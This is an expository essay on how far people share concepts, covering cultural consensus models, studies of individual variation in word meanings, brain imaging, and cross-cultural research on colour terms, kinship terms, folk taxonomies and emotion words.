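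The usual test can also miss a division within a group. Suppose eleven cooks and nine botanists say whether each of 40 plants is a vegetable. They agree about 30, such as carrots and oak trees, and disagree about ten, including tomatoes and cucumbers. Nobody makes a mistake, so the cooks always match one another, as do the botanists, while a cook and a botanist match on 75% of the plants, or 0.5 after the correction. The first eigenvalue is slightly more than three times the second, and everyone's competence is positive, at about 0.90 for the cooks and 0.81 for the botanists, so the group passes the test. The model then gives odds of more than 100,000 to 1 that a tomato is a vegetable, although only eleven of the twenty people said it was.

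For two equal camps, leaving sampling error aside, the ratio of the first eigenvalue to the second is the share of questions on which the camps agree divided by the share on which they differ. If the camps hold two concepts that coincide on 90% of the cases in a questionnaire, the ratio is 9 to 1. Adding easy questions raises the ratio further, even if the camps still disagree on every contested case.

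For *Cultural Theories of Postpartum Bleeding in Matlab, Bangladesh* (2009), Sibley, Hruschka and colleagues asked 149 people in a rural area 234 yes–no questions about the signs, causes and treatments of bleeding after childbirth. The 135 lay women and traditional birth attendants easily passed the test for consensus, with an eigenvalue ratio of 5.5 and an average competence of 0.59. The researchers excluded the other 14 people, who were skilled attendants such as doctors, nurses and midwives, from that analysis. The skilled attendants differed significantly from the lay women on only 9% of the questions and from the traditional attendants on 6%. The researchers may well have missed smaller differences, because there were so few skilled attendants and the correction for making hundreds of comparisons was strict.

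Some of the disagreements concerned whether a mother would get the right treatment. If the womb fails to contract after the birth, 93% of skilled attendants would massage the abdomen firmly, compared with 24% of traditional attendants and 37% of lay women. None of the skilled attendants thought malevolent spirits cause life-threatening bleeding, while 78% of traditional attendants and 84% of lay women did. Hruschka, Sibley and colleagues (2008), in *When there is more than one answer key*, concluded that Matlab has two cultural models, one associated with each kind of birth attendant. If they had pooled everyone's answers, the 14 skilled attendants would have looked like slightly less competent members of the majority.

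### Models with several answer keys

The remedy is to allow more than one key. In Anders and colleagues' model for ratings on a continuous scale, each person answers from one of several keys, and the program estimates the keys and who uses which. The correlation between two people is then the product of three numbers: each person's correlation with their own key, and the correlation between the two keys. If both people use the same key, the third number is 1 and the original rule holds. If the keys differ, more than one factor is needed to explain the table of correlations. The researcher tries different numbers of keys and checks which number best reproduces the pattern of eigenvalues in the real data. *Cultural Consensus Theory for the Ordinal Data Case* (Anders and Batchelder, 2015) does the same for ratings in ordered categories.

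These models also allow questions to vary in difficulty and account for people's habits in using a scale. Anders and colleagues imagine someone rating how dangerous it is to eat various Pacific fish after the Fukushima nuclear accident. This person rates every fish as more dangerous than the consensus does, and sees little difference between them. The model attributes this to two response biases, a shift towards one end of the scale and a compression of the differences. That seems right if the person just likes high numbers, but someone with a broad concept of danger would give the same ratings. The model treats this difference in concepts as bias, so it will not appear in the inferred answer key.

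Another limitation of the earlier models is that a key is just a list of answers, so a group's rating of butter can't be used to predict its rating of margarine. Gürkan and Suchow (2023), in *Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus*, address this by representing each item with an embedding from a pretrained neural network. Each group has a set of weights, and its shared rating of an item is the weighted sum of the numbers in the item's embedding. Suppose one group judges foods unhealthy mainly for sugar and another mainly for fat. If the embeddings capture sugar and fat, the two groups' weights will differ, and the model can predict how each would rate a pastry that nobody has rated. The model also adds keys as needed to fit the data, up to a limit that keeps the computation manageable.

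They tested the model on 40 sets of ratings, covering the healthiness of foods, the risks of technologies, the effectiveness of leaders, the funniness of jokes and first impressions of faces. For each set, they fitted the model to about four-fifths of the items and predicted people's ratings of the rest. The original consensus model explained almost none of the variation in those ratings, because it cannot generalise to new items. Adding embeddings but keeping a single key explained 33% on average, and allowing several keys raised this to 41%. All 40 sets were fit best by more than one key. The average was 4.8, though in 23 sets one key covered at least half of the people.

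Allowing for several keys improved predictions about new items in most of the sets, which is good evidence that people differ systematically. The number of keys is less reliable. For jokes, the model found 12 but predicted no better than it did with one. For judgments of how old a face looks, it found two, but nearly everybody used the same one. In one analysis of the leadership ratings, it found six. When Gürkan and Suchow stopped it from adjusting for how widely each person spreads their ratings, it found one, and when they instead had it assume that everyone was equally competent, it found ten. So whether those people had one concept of a good leader or ten depended on assumptions about how they fill in rating scales. Age, sex and similar characteristics did not explain who used which key, so a researcher could not have found the groups by comparing, say, men with women.

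*Exploring Public Opinion on Responsible AI* (2024) has since used a model with an unlimited number of keys to study how the public judges AI. Such models still give each person exactly one key, though Gürkan and Suchow acknowledge that people may follow different norms in different settings. If Carla excuses a falsehood about soup but calls a similar one in a job reference dishonest, the model has to assign her to one group and treat some of her answers as errors.

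## Do people who speak the same language share the same concepts?

In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023) concluded that there are several concepts of a penguin, even among people in one country who speak the same language. This is more surprising than finding several concepts of a good leader or a funny joke. Their evidence for variation is good, but it mostly concerns how people compare penguins with other animals, not which animals they call penguins.

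### Is a penguin more like a chicken or a whale?

Marti and colleagues recruited 1,799 people in the United States through Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. Half answered questions about ten animals and half about ten politicians. Each person had one target, such as a finch, and saw the other nine items in all 36 pairs. For each pair, they chose the item more similar to the target, for example whether a whale or a penguin is more similar to a finch. They saw every pair twice, and each time they guessed how many people out of 100 would agree with them. About 90 people worked on each target.

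According to the article, two randomly chosen people gave the same answer only 50% of the time. People were not answering at random, since they repeated their own answer 88% of the time.

To count the variants of each concept, the researchers sorted people into clusters with a model called a Chinese restaurant process. The model assigns people one at a time. Each person usually joins an existing cluster, with a probability proportional to its size, and occasionally starts a new one. This rule alone makes a few large clusters likelier than many small ones. The model then takes the answers into account, assuming that people in the same cluster answer alike apart from the inconsistency individuals show when they answer the same questions twice. Since a typical person changes about four answers out of 36, two people who differ on four questions can easily belong to the same cluster, but two who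 differ on fifteen probably can't.

The model found 5 to 13 clusters for each animal and 9 to 19 for each politician, with each cluster representing a variant of the concept. The probability that two randomly chosen people shared a variant ranged from 14% to 70% for animals and from 13% to 33% for politicians.

Marti and colleagues also used a formula that ecologists use to count species to estimate how many variants their sample had missed. If many clusters contain only one person, there are probably more to find. In its basic form, the formula squares the number of one-person clusters and divides by twice the number of two-person clusters. A sample with four one-person clusters and two two-person clusters, out of ten in all, has probably missed about 4²/(2 × 2) = 4 clusters. For some words, the estimated total was around 50.

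### Do people really disagree half the time?

The 50% figure cannot be an ordinary match rate. If a share *p* of people choose one of two answers, the probability that two random people match is

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

which is never below one half, apart from a tiny correction for small samples. Duan and Lupyan (2023), in *Divergence in Word Meanings and its Consequence for Communication*, mention that 55% of Marti and colleagues' participants thought a seal more like a penguin than a whale. Two random people would match on that question 50.5% of the time. An average of 50% would require every question to be about as divisive, including whether a finch is more like a robin or a whale. The article also gives a range from 33% to 62% for different words, and 33% is impossible for a match rate.

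Marti and colleagues do not explain how they calculated the figure. If they corrected it for chance, as consensus analysts do, 50% would mean people matched on 75% of the questions. The true rate is uncertain, but it must be well above half.

The model computes the clusters from the answers themselves, so they do not depend on this figure. Marti and colleagues say that more questions, or questions about odder cases, might reveal more variants, so the count of 13 finch concepts reflects the questionnaire as much as the people who answered it. The clusters also depend on the 88% consistency in people's repeated answers. People answered each question twice in one session, so they may have remembered their first answer, or adopted a rule such as "go by habitat" that they would have forgotten by the next day. In that case, some of the clusters are temporary.

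Duan and Lupyan found that some people seem to have a general rule for comparing things. They asked people whether a lion is more like a horse, a fellow mammal, or an alligator, which resembles it in other ways, such as how it lives. Most people relied heavily on biological classes, but a minority relied on them much less. In a second experiment with 80 people, those who preferred biological classes for animals also tended to prefer categories for artefacts, saying for example that a train is more like a motorcycle than a platform. The correlation was only 0.33, but it suggests that some of the "variants" of "seal" reflect a general habit of comparing things in a certain way rather than anything specific to seals.

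### Two thirds will agree with me

On average, people guessed that about two thirds of others would agree with them, almost regardless of how many did. Their guesses rose only when true agreement was above about 80%. Even when hardly anyone shared their answer, people thought they were in the majority. Marti and colleagues link this to the false consensus effect, the tendency to overestimate how many others share one's opinions.

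But two thirds is a reasonable guess for someone who knows only their own answer. If every split from 0 to 100% is equally likely in advance, that person should expect two thirds of other people to give the same answer. And if people matched on about 75% of the questions, their guesses were on average slightly too low. This makes it unclear whether people overestimate agreement in general, but the experiment does show that they have only a rough idea of which of their own answers are unusual. That may matter more in practice, because someone who does not know that their concept is unusual has no reason to explain it.

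### Are seals graceful?

For a second experiment, Marti and colleagues had 16 people list adjectives for the same animals and politicians. They then asked 1,000 others yes-no questions such as whether a finch is smart. Each person answered questions about 105 features for two animals or two politicians, all of them twice, and gave the same answer both times 86% of the time. The model found 6 to 11 clusters for each animal and 6 to 16 for each politician.

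These ranges are close to those in the first experiment. The researchers also report a cosine similarity of 0.92 between the two experiments' counts for each word. This is weak evidence that the counts agree, because counts in these ranges would score roughly 0.9 even in shuffled order. Cosine similarity is high for almost any two lists of positive numbers that do not vary much.

The individual features are more informative. Nearly everyone agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, and that Donald Trump is rich and not humble. They disagreed about whether seals are graceful and whether Trump is interesting. As Marti and colleagues acknowledge, two people who disagree about whether seals are graceful may have the same idea of a seal but different ideas of grace. Even if they do see seals differently, they would recognise the same animals as seals, just as Joanna and Katy would recognise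 the same snakes while disagreeing about whether snakes are slimy. People therefore seem to agree on plain facts about common animals and on which animals are clear members of each category, but to differ in their comparisons and evaluations. How similar their concepts appear will depend on which of these features a questionnaire includes.

Studies that ask people directly what a word covers have found a similar pattern. In 1973 the linguist William Labov varied the width, depth and contents of vessels, and whether they had a handle. People differed widely in which ones they called cups, mugs, bowls or vases, but they disagreed less about typical examples. In 1978 McCloskey and Glucksberg found that people also disagreed mostly about atypical cases in other categories.

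Atypical cases can be common, though. The US Census Bureau has asked people whether they have smoked at least 100 cigarettes in their lives. Duan and Lupyan describe a follow-up in which about half of respondents had counted only puffs they inhaled. For 54%, a single puff was enough to count as smoking a cigarette, while 23% counted only cigarettes they finished. Across 37 concepts in such survey questions, only 51% of respondents endorsed the majority interpretation. These disagreements are about which cases a word covers, unlike disagreements about whether seals are graceful, so two people with identical smoking histories could give opposite answers.

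People who disagree about a borderline case may have different concepts, or they may share a concept and find the case hard to judge. Liu, Marjieh and colleagues (2025), in *Two paths to variation in semantic judgments*, tried to separate these possibilities with cartoon faces. They had 253 people adjust the mouth, eyebrows and other features, one at a time, to make a face look as happy, as sad or as ambiguous as possible. Each person passed the face on to the next. Another 684 people then rated the emotions in the resulting faces.

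When people judged whether faces showed positive or negative emotions, they disagreed most about the ambiguous ones. But when they rated how happy a face was, their ratings varied more for the faces designed to look happy than for the ambiguous ones. They agreed more about how sad a happy face looked, and the researchers suggest that it may be easier to agree on what a concept is not than on what it is. Some of this agreement may arise because ratings near the bottom of a scale have little room to vary. If the suggestion is right, the shared core consists partly of agreement about what a concept excludes, such as agreement that a face is not sad even when people disagree about how happy it is.

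### What people write when they define a plant

More recently, in the 2026 preprint *Concept Representations in Vector Space*, Durstewitz and Buehler asked 125 people to explain nine concepts in their own words: plant, flower, rose, clothing, jacket, blazer, game, board game and chess. Each definition was 100 to 150 characters long. They turned the definitions into embeddings and measured how close together the embeddings were.

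The researchers measured sharedness as (1 + *c*)/2, where *c* is the average cosine similarity between two people's definitions of a concept. It ranged from 0.787 for "plant" to 0.847 for "jacket". These scores don't mean that people share about 80% of a concept, because definitions of different concepts also score high. The average cosine between a definition of a rose and a definition of a jacket was 0.33, which gives a score of 0.67. One person's "rose" and another's "flower" score 0.80, higher than two people's definitions of "plant". The scores are useful for comparing concepts with each other. Definitions of broad concepts such as "plant" and "game" were generally less alike than those of narrow ones such as "rose" and "chess", and this order changed little when the researchers used other embedding software. They found no sign that people agree more about natural kinds than about artefacts,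 though with only nine concepts this is weak evidence.

They also report that differences between individuals account for 65 to 73% of the variance in the distances between definitions. This means that some people's definitions are far from nearly everyone's while others' are close to most, as in almost any scatter of points, where a point at the edge is far from most of the others. It does not mean that 65 to 73% of a concept's meaning is personal. Each person defined each concept only once, so we can't tell from this figure whether someone who defined a plant unusually has an unusual concept of a plant or just happened to word the definition oddly that day. Four-fifths of the participants were not native speakers of English, which may have added to the differences in wording.

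The study included a better test of whether the definitions reveal people's concepts. Participants chose which of two descriptions better fitted their understanding of a word, for example a tall oak in a forest or a potted orchid for "plant". A program predicted that they would choose the description whose embedding was closer to that of their definition. It was right 63.0% of the time with the participant's own definition and 60.6% of the time with a stranger's, a statistically reliable but small difference. By the study's counts, always guessing the more popular description, without using the definitions, would have been right 72% of the time.

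Even so, individuals seem to have their own ideas of a typical plant or game, at least within one session. When participants saw a question twice, they repeated their choice 89% of the time, while the counts imply that two random participants matched on about 64% of the choices. Short definitions capture very little of these individual ideas. Their embeddings can be used to measure how similarly people describe a concept, and to identify which concept a definition is about even without the word itself. But they can't be used to determine where a person draws the concept's boundary, since two people could give the same dictionary definition of "plant" and still disagree about whether seaweed is one.

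### Concepts in the scanner

Brain imaging doesn't require people to put their concepts into words, but its results so far conflict. After a small study in 2016, the neuroscientist Jack Gallant told the American public radio network NPR that it was remarkable how similarly meaning maps across different people's brains (Greenfieldboyce and Brumfiel, 2016, *Scans show the brain groups words by meaning*). Nine years later, he and two colleagues published *Individual differences shape conceptual representation in the brain*, a study in which 24 people listened to stories in a scanner. According to Durstewitz and Buehler, patterns specific to one person explained over 30% of the variance in that person's responses and less than 2% in anyone else's.

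Both findings could be right, because people may process similar topics in roughly the same places and still differ in the details. Tuckute (2025) found only two robustly shared components of the brain's response to language, which together accounted for about 32% of the explainable variance. One tracked how difficult the language was to process and the other how abstract its meaning was, so neither would distinguish a penguin from a whale.

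Several studies have asked whether people differ more over abstract words, which include "harm" and "honesty". *Idiosyncratic Tower of Babel* (Wang and Bi, 2021) compared 20 adults' ratings of how 90 Chinese nouns relate, and their brain activity for the same nouns. The nouns ranged from physical objects to "relationship" and "effect" (Concepticon, *Concept list Wang 2021 90*). People differed more on both measures the more abstract the word was.

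Botch and Finn (2024), in *Neural representations of concreteness and concrete concepts are specific to the individual*, complicated this result by also comparing each person's brain patterns across stories. In scans of 45 people who had each listened to four stories, the patterns for concrete words were fairly stable from one story to another, while those for abstract words varied more, even within one person. Low agreement between people about an abstract word may therefore mean that nobody responds to it in a stable way, rather than that each person has a stable concept of their own.

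Mazurchuk, Binder and colleagues (2026), in *Inter-Subject Neural Reliability Increases with Conceptual Abstractness*, found the opposite of Wang and Bi's result. In three experiments with 44, 44 and 23 people and a total of 806 nouns, brain patterns were more alike across people for abstract words than for concrete ones. They suggest that social and emotional experience anchors abstract words as the senses anchor concrete ones. That is plausible, but the similarity could also arise because many abstract words activate the same social and emotional regions. Two people may both process "betrayal" as social and unpleasant but disagree about what counts as a betrayal. The scans therefore don't settle whether people differ more over abstract words, though Wang and Bi's ratings remain some evidence that they do.

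### How people talk without sharing concepts

If concepts vary this much, we need to explain how people still understand each other. Kabbach and Herbelot (2021), in *Avoiding Conflict*, review the usual explanation, that growing up in a community teaches people to attach similar concepts to the same words. A child who thought "dog" meant any four-legged mammal would soon call a sheep a dog and confuse people. This could also explain why people share a core and differ around it. Conversation corrects the differences that cause trouble, but people can go on disagreeing about whether a penguin is more like a chicken or a whale because it hardly ever matters.

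Other researchers in their review argue that speakers need only agree about the situation they are discussing. Speakers rely on common ground, the knowledge that each assumes the other has, and they settle on words as they talk, which psychologists call entrainment. If someone at the sink calls a wide, shallow cup "the bowl", a helper can use that name too until the washing-up is done, without either person changing their general concept of a bowl.

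People can sometimes communicate successfully without even agreeing about the situation they are discussing. In an example that Kabbach and Herbelot adapt, one person has met only tiny dogs like chihuahuas, and another only large ones like German shepherds. They can tell each other that they like dogs and have one at home, and the conversation goes well although each imagines a very different animal. Kabbach and Herbelot call concepts compatible when they differ but nothing either person says reveals the difference. The difference here would become apparent if the first person offered to look after the other's dog in a studio flat.

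They also simulated the problem with models that learn word meanings from text, training each on a different collection to represent a different background. They could often make two models' word spaces fit together better by selecting dimensions that did not correlate with each other. They conclude that communication may not require similar backgrounds, and is better thought of as avoiding conflict than as maximising agreement. The simulations are only suggestive about people, because people do not choose dimensions from a matrix. But the dog example alone shows that a successful conversation is weak evidence that two people share a concept.

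The differences matter more when people cannot ask questions. In Duan and Lupyan's third experiment, one person saw a word and wrote three clues, such as "dog", "rope" and "walk" for "leash", and another person later tried to guess the word from them. Pairs who relied on categories to a similar degree guessed slightly more successfully, though the effect was barely significant. In a face-to-face conversation, the guesser could have asked for another clue. The smokers answering the census survey could have asked what counted as a cigarette if they had realized it was unclear.

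The designers of early computer systems wanted people to operate programs by typing ordinary verbs, but in the research that Kabbach and Herbelot cite, agreement on which word to use for a given function was only between 0.07 and 0.18. A colleague who hears "remove" instead of "delete" will work out what the speaker wants or ask, but those programs could do neither, which made them practically unusable.

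## Do different cultures divide colours, kin, living things and emotions alike?

People who speak the same language correct one another's words from childhood, which could explain why they share the core of most concepts. Speakers of unrelated languages don't correct one another this way, so if they still group colours or animals similarly, there must be another reason, such as human eyesight, the nature of the animals, or the demands of communication. Researchers have looked for such similarities in colour, kinship, living things and emotion.

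### Colour

In 1969 Brent Berlin and Paul Kay proposed that every language draws its basic colour terms from the same 11 categories: black, white, red, yellow, green, blue, brown, purple, pink, orange and grey. A language's basic terms are the smallest set of simple words with which a speaker can name any colour. English has all 11, and some languages have far fewer. Berlin and Kay also proposed that languages acquire the categories in a partly fixed order. In the current version of their sequence, a language with two terms has one for white, red and yellow and another for black, green and blue. A third term separates white from red and yellow. Green and blue often share a word even after red and yellow have their own.

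Berlin and Kay had studied only 20 languages, most of them by testing a single speaker around San Francisco, and every speaker also knew English. Critics suspected that the similarities came from contact with English or with industrial society. The World Color Survey began in 1976 to check the claims on a larger scale. Kay and Cook's *World Color Survey* describes how linguist-missionaries collected data from speakers of 110 unwritten languages, on average 24 per language. They showed each speaker 330 colour chips, one at a time, and recorded the name given to each. The chips covered 40 hues at eight levels of lightness, plus ten shades from black through grey to white. Each speaker then picked the best example of every basic colour term.

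Looking for clusters in such data by eye is unreliable, because people see clusters even in random dots. Kay and Regier (2003), in *Resolving the question of color naming universals*, therefore ran a statistical test. They represented each colour term by the average position of its chips, in a colour space where distances approximate how different two colours look. For each term *c* in each language *l*, they found the nearest term *c*\* in every other language *l*\* and added up the distances:

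$$D = \sum_{l,\,l^*}\;\sum_{c \in l}\;\min_{c^* \in l^*}\text{distance}(c, c^*)$$

A low *D* means that different languages put their terms in similar places. To see how low *D* would be by chance, Kay and Regier turned each language's terms around the colour circle by a random angle, which kept the spacing of the terms within each language but removed any alignment between languages. In all 1,000 trials, *D* was higher than in the real data. They also counted the speakers' terms whose average position fell at each chip. The 11 chips at the centres of the English terms had 153 each, compared with 61 for the rest.

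This is strong evidence against the view that languages divide colours arbitrarily, but it concerns the centres of categories, not their edges. Two words can have the same centre even if one covers twice as many chips. A category's centre also may not be its best example. The survey has a peak between English green and blue, which Kay and Regier attribute to the many languages with one word for both. The middle of such a category is a blue-green that speakers may not consider a good example. According to Kay and Cook, the best examples people choose cluster even more tightly across languages than the centres do.

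The relativists' best evidence concerns the boundaries between colour categories. Speakers of Berinmo, in Papua New Guinea, put some of these boundaries in different places from English speakers. They are better at telling two colours apart from memory when the colours lie on opposite sides of a Berinmo boundary, and English speakers have the same advantage at English boundaries. Kay and Cook reply that in later statistical comparisons Berinmo fit the universal tendencies, although a few other languages did not. But a language can follow a statistical tendency and still have boundaries of its own, and those boundaries evidently affect what its speakers remember.

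Other critics doubt that the words describe only colour. Some colour terms in Hanunóo, a language of the Philippines, also seem to convey dryness or freshness. The survey could not have detected this, because its chips differ only in colour. If a word means both "green" and "fresh", a speaker who sees a green chip will use it, and the researcher will record it as a word for green. The chips also vary in vividness as well as hue and lightness, since each has the highest saturation available for its hue and lightness. Witzel objected in *New Insights Into the Evolution of Color Terms* that this might produce some of the apparent regularities.

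Witzel was responding to a study of the Hadza, hunter-gatherers in Tanzania, who left many colours unnamed and rarely agreed on names for the others. Lindsey, Brown and colleagues replied in *Hadza Color Terms Are Sparse, Diverse, and Distributed* (2016). They accept that vividness is associated with how people named the colours, but not that this undermines their conclusions. They maintain that colour categories familiar from other languages appear among the Hadza, but only when many people's use of colour terms is analysed together. The community as a whole therefore has a colour system that perhaps few of its members have individually.

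Delwin Lindsey and Angela Brown had already found differences of this kind throughout the World Color Survey. In 2009 they grouped its 2,367 speakers by how each person named the chips, regardless of language. The speakers fell into between three and six naming systems, which turned up in unrelated languages around the world. Most languages had speakers of more than one system, so one person might have a single word for green and blue while a neighbour separated them. Knowing a person's language is therefore not enough to know how they divide colours.

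### Why colour terms are similar but not identical

A useful colour vocabulary lets listeners work out roughly which colour a speaker means. A simple one has few distinctions to learn. These aims conflict, and the theory of efficient communication holds that languages strike good compromises between them. In 2018 Noga Zaslavsky and colleagues, including Regier, expressed this for colour as a quantity to minimise:

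$$F = I(M;W) - \beta\, I(W;U)$$

Here *M* is what the speaker has in mind, *W* is the word and *U* is the colour itself. The first term is the vocabulary's complexity, the number of bits of information that a word carries about what the speaker has in mind. One word for everything gives 0 bits, two words that each cover half of all cases give 1 bit, and four that each cover a quarter give 2. The second term is accuracy, the information that the word gives a listener about the colour, and β is the weight given to accuracy. A vocabulary is efficient if no other vocabulary of equal complexity is more accurate. Zaslavsky and colleagues found that real languages come close to this limit.

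In this theory, the regularities arise partly because confusing two colours that look alike does little harm, so an efficient vocabulary gives them the same word. Human colour space is also irregular, which makes some divisions better than others. Kay and Cook describe a model that simply kept the colours within each category as similar as possible, and its categories fitted the survey well. The theory also allows for variation, since languages with different values of β will have different numbers of colour words. Several vocabularies with the same number of words may be almost equally efficient, which could be why neighbours can use different systems.

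In *Communicating artificial neural networks develop efficient color-naming systems* (2021), Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues trained pairs of neural networks to play a game in which one had to tell the other which colour it had been shown. The networks developed vocabularies that balanced accuracy and complexity much as human languages do, though this depended on their having to use discrete symbols. Chaabouni and colleagues conclude that efficient naming does not require human biology. That seems right, but which colours share a word still depends on which colours look similar, so a creature with different eyes could have an equally efficient vocabulary that people would find baffling.

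Speakers can also communicate when they use colour names somewhat differently. In *The color communication game*, Brown and Lindsey (2023) asked one person in each of 70 English-speaking and 63 Somali-speaking pairs to name 30 colour samples, and the other to guess which sample each name referred to. The guesses showed that people understood the names as categories. The word "blue" usually narrows the choice considerably, even if the speaker and listener draw its boundary at slightly different shades.

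### Kin

English speakers call any brother of a parent "uncle". *Predictive Structure Emerges During the Generalisation of Kin Terms to New Referents* (Hallam, Jordan and colleagues, 2025) reports that Hindi has three words for these men: *māmā* for a mother's brother, *tāū* for a father's older brother and *cācā* for a father's younger brother. In Hawaiian, *makuakane* covers all of them and the speaker's father.

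Languages use few of the possible systems of kinship terms. In 1967 Nerlove and Romney considered eight kinds of sibling, distinguished by the sibling's age relative to the speaker, the sibling's sex and the speaker's sex. These eight kinds can be grouped in 4,140 ways, but Nerlove and Romney found only 23 of them among 245 languages, and 15 of those accounted for more than 95% of the languages. In *No universals in the cultural evolution of kinship terminology* (2020), Passmore and Jordan put the number of possible systems for siblings, cousins, parents and parents' siblings together at more than 10 billion.

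These totals make the regularity look more surprising than it is. Most of the 4,140 systems are absurd, and nobody would expect to find them. One, for example, has a single word for a man's older brother and a woman's younger sister, and another word for all other siblings. The puzzle is why languages use some sensible systems and not others.

Charles Kemp and Regier applied the idea of efficient communication to this problem in 2012. They measured a system's complexity by the length of the rules needed to define its terms. For informativeness, they calculated how much a listener still does not know after hearing the word:

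$$\text{cost} = \sum_i p(i)\,\log_2\frac{1}{P(i \mid w_i)}$$

Here *p*(*i*) is how often people refer to relative *i*, *w<sub>i</sub>* is the word for that relative, and *P*(*i* | *w<sub>i</sub>*) is the probability that a listener who hears the word will think of the right relative. Suppose that someone is talking about their mother's older brother. "Uncle" could mean an older or younger brother of either parent. If these four are equally likely, the listener needs log₂ 4 = 2 more bits of information to identify the right one. Hindi *māmā* leaves two equally likely possibilities, so the listener needs 1 more bit. Hawaiian *makuakane* leaves five, including the father, so the listener needs about 2.3. Hindi is more informative here but has more kinship terms to learn.

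Kemp and Regier found that the kinship systems of hundreds of languages were close to the best possible trade-off between being simple and telling listeners which relative is meant. English, Hindi and Hawaiian can all be efficient because they balance these two goals differently. A system with many complicated terms that still left listeners guessing would be inefficient, and no language seems to have one.

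Hallam and colleagues looked for a further constraint, that terms in one generation should help people predict those in the next. In English, an uncle's child is always a cousin. If English merged "father" and "uncle" into "funcle" but kept "brother" and "cousin", speakers would have to remember which funcles' sons are brothers and which are cousins. Merging "brother" and "cousin" as well would restore the pattern. The researchers measured how uncertain someone would be about the term for a child given the term for the parent, and vice versa. They then compared 731 real kinship systems with versions whose sibling and cousin terms they had shuffled. The real systems were significantly more predictable overall.

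Comparing real kin vocabularies with shuffled ones is a weak test, since a shuffled vocabulary may call one of an uncle's sons "cousin" and another "sister". But Hallam and colleagues also taught people artificial kin terms and asked them to name new relatives. People tended to choose names that kept the system predictable, though they also wanted to distinguish relatives by features such as gender. This is better evidence that learning helps to produce the pattern.

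Efficiency explains why some systems are missing, but not why Hindi has separate words for different kinds of uncle and Hawaiian does not. Anthropologists have often tried to explain such differences by social customs. For example, a society where people may marry some cousins but not others might be expected to have separate words for the two groups. Passmore and Jordan tested 18 such theories on 176 societies that speak Austronesian, Bantu or Uto-Aztecan languages, taking into account that related languages may have inherited the same system. Only 19 of the 57 tests supported the theory being tested. Two theories had support in two of the language families, and none had support in all three.

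How often people need to mention their relatives may also matter, because a kinship vocabulary that suits people who do so often might be needlessly detailed for people who rarely do. *Word choice is coupled with grammar* (2026) reports an experiment in which speakers of 22 languages described pictures, arranged them and told stories about them. Speakers of some languages were much more likely than speakers of others to refer to someone with a kin term.

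Within a single language, people seem to agree closely about how kin terms relate. In *Culture as Shared Cognitive Representations*, Romney, Boyd and colleagues (1996) took six measurements of how similar each of 122 English speakers considered various kin terms. One shared map of these similarities accounted for 70 to 90% of the variability, and the researchers called people's representations "virtually identical". They expected the same to be true of animals and emotions. Marti and colleagues' later results for penguins and finches suggest that this expectation was too optimistic, perhaps because everybody learns definitions for kin terms, whereas animals can be compared in many different ways.

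Even for kin, people who share a map of how terms relate may draw the boundaries of those terms differently. Widmer, Romney and Boyd (1999) added step-relatives and found that American college students of different sexes, ethnicities and first languages shared one map, in which the distinction between blood relatives and step-relatives was crucial. Two students could agree that "stepfather" belongs some way from "father" and still disagree about whether "father's name" on a form means the stepfather who raised them.

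### Living things

People everywhere sort plants and animals into groups within groups. The folk taxonomies that Berlin and other anthropologists recorded typically have broad classes such as tree and bird, which contain kinds such as oak and robin, which may in turn have varieties. People in very different societies tend to recognise the same groups at the level of oaks and robins, and these groups often match biologists' species or genera.

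Boster attributes this largely to the organisms. An animal with feathers almost certainly has a beak and lays eggs, so features come in bundles, with gaps between them. Soil has no obvious places to divide it, because its colour and texture vary continuously and independently. The K'ekchi' Maya maize farmers he worked with classed soils mainly as "good earth" or "bad earth", according to whether maize would grow there.

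Boster also shows why people rarely name every combination of independent features. With six features that each have two values, they would need 2⁶ = 64 words for the combinations, but only 12 for the values. Calling a soil "red" and "sandy" is easier than learning a separate word for red, sandy soil. But a word like "robin" is worth learning because it conveys many features at once.

If people group birds by the birds' own features, those who have never seen the birds before should group them much as people who know them well do. In the 1980s Boster gave American students specimens of South American birds to sort. The students' groups resembled those in the naming systems of the Aguaruna and Huambisa people in Peru, who live among the birds. The students could not have learned these groupings from the Aguaruna or the Huambisa, which is good evidence that the similarity comes from the birds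 and from how people see them.

Broader classes vary more. Ralph Bulmer reported in 1967 that the Kalam of New Guinea do not class the cassowary, a large flightless bird, with other birds, but do include bats. Biologists class cassowaries as birds and bats as mammals, but a class of flying animals is also sensible. *Symmetry in category systems across languages* uses Cecil Brown's collection of "life-form terms", such as words for trees and birds, from many languages. It notes the criticism that "life form" is not a category that applies across languages, and that the collection omits many broad classes that matter to people for ecological or economic reasons. A search limited to words like "tree" and "bird" would miss an equally important word for edible plants.

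Two groups can also have similar taxonomies but reason with them differently. In a 1997 study, Alejandro López, Scott Atran and colleagues asked Itza' Maya adults in Guatemala and students at the University of Michigan to sort mammals from their own regions. Consensus analysis indicated that members of each group shared a taxonomy, and both taxonomies corresponded fairly closely to the evolutionary one. The researchers then asked about imaginary diseases, for example whether rats and mice having a disease is better evidence that all mammals can get it than tapirs and squirrels having it.

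The students usually chose tapirs and squirrels, reasoning that a disease found in two very different mammals probably affects the mammals in between. The Itza' generally did not reason this way, and often considered how the animals might have caught the disease. If a tapir and a squirrel both have it, perhaps a bat bit them, in which case their infections may be weak evidence about mammals in general. This is a reasonable inference for people who know how the animals live. Later research found that many American tree experts also reasoned about how diseases spread, so the difference may have more to do with knowledge of local ecology than with being Maya.

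Douglas Medin, Norbert Ross and colleagues compared experienced Menominee and majority-culture fishermen in Wisconsin, two groups with similar expertise. Both groups sorted the names of local fish. Consensus analysis found a model that all the experts shared, but the Menominee also agreed with one another in ways the shared model did not explain. They were more likely than the majority-culture experts to group fish by habitat. When the researchers asked about many pairs of fish in quick succession, the Menominee reported more ways in which one species affects another, while the majority-culture experts tended to mention adult fish eating smaller ones.

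When the researchers asked about fewer pairs and allowed more time, this difference largely disappeared. The majority-culture experts knew about the other relationships but had not thought of them as readily. The two groups would therefore have seemed to hold different beliefs about fish on a quick test but the same beliefs on a slow one. The quick test may still be better for predicting what someone will do in a hurry.

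### Emotion

Emotions lack the visible features of living things and the genealogical definitions of kin terms. In 1997 Romney, Carmella Moore and Craig Rusch asked English and Japanese speakers to judge the similarity of 15 common emotion terms, such as "anger", "fear" and "love", in their own languages. The two groups' judgements were much alike, with small but reliable differences. The researchers concluded that English and Japanese speakers share a single model of how these emotions relate. But the study used only terms with translations in both languages, so it could not include emotions that have a word in only one of them.

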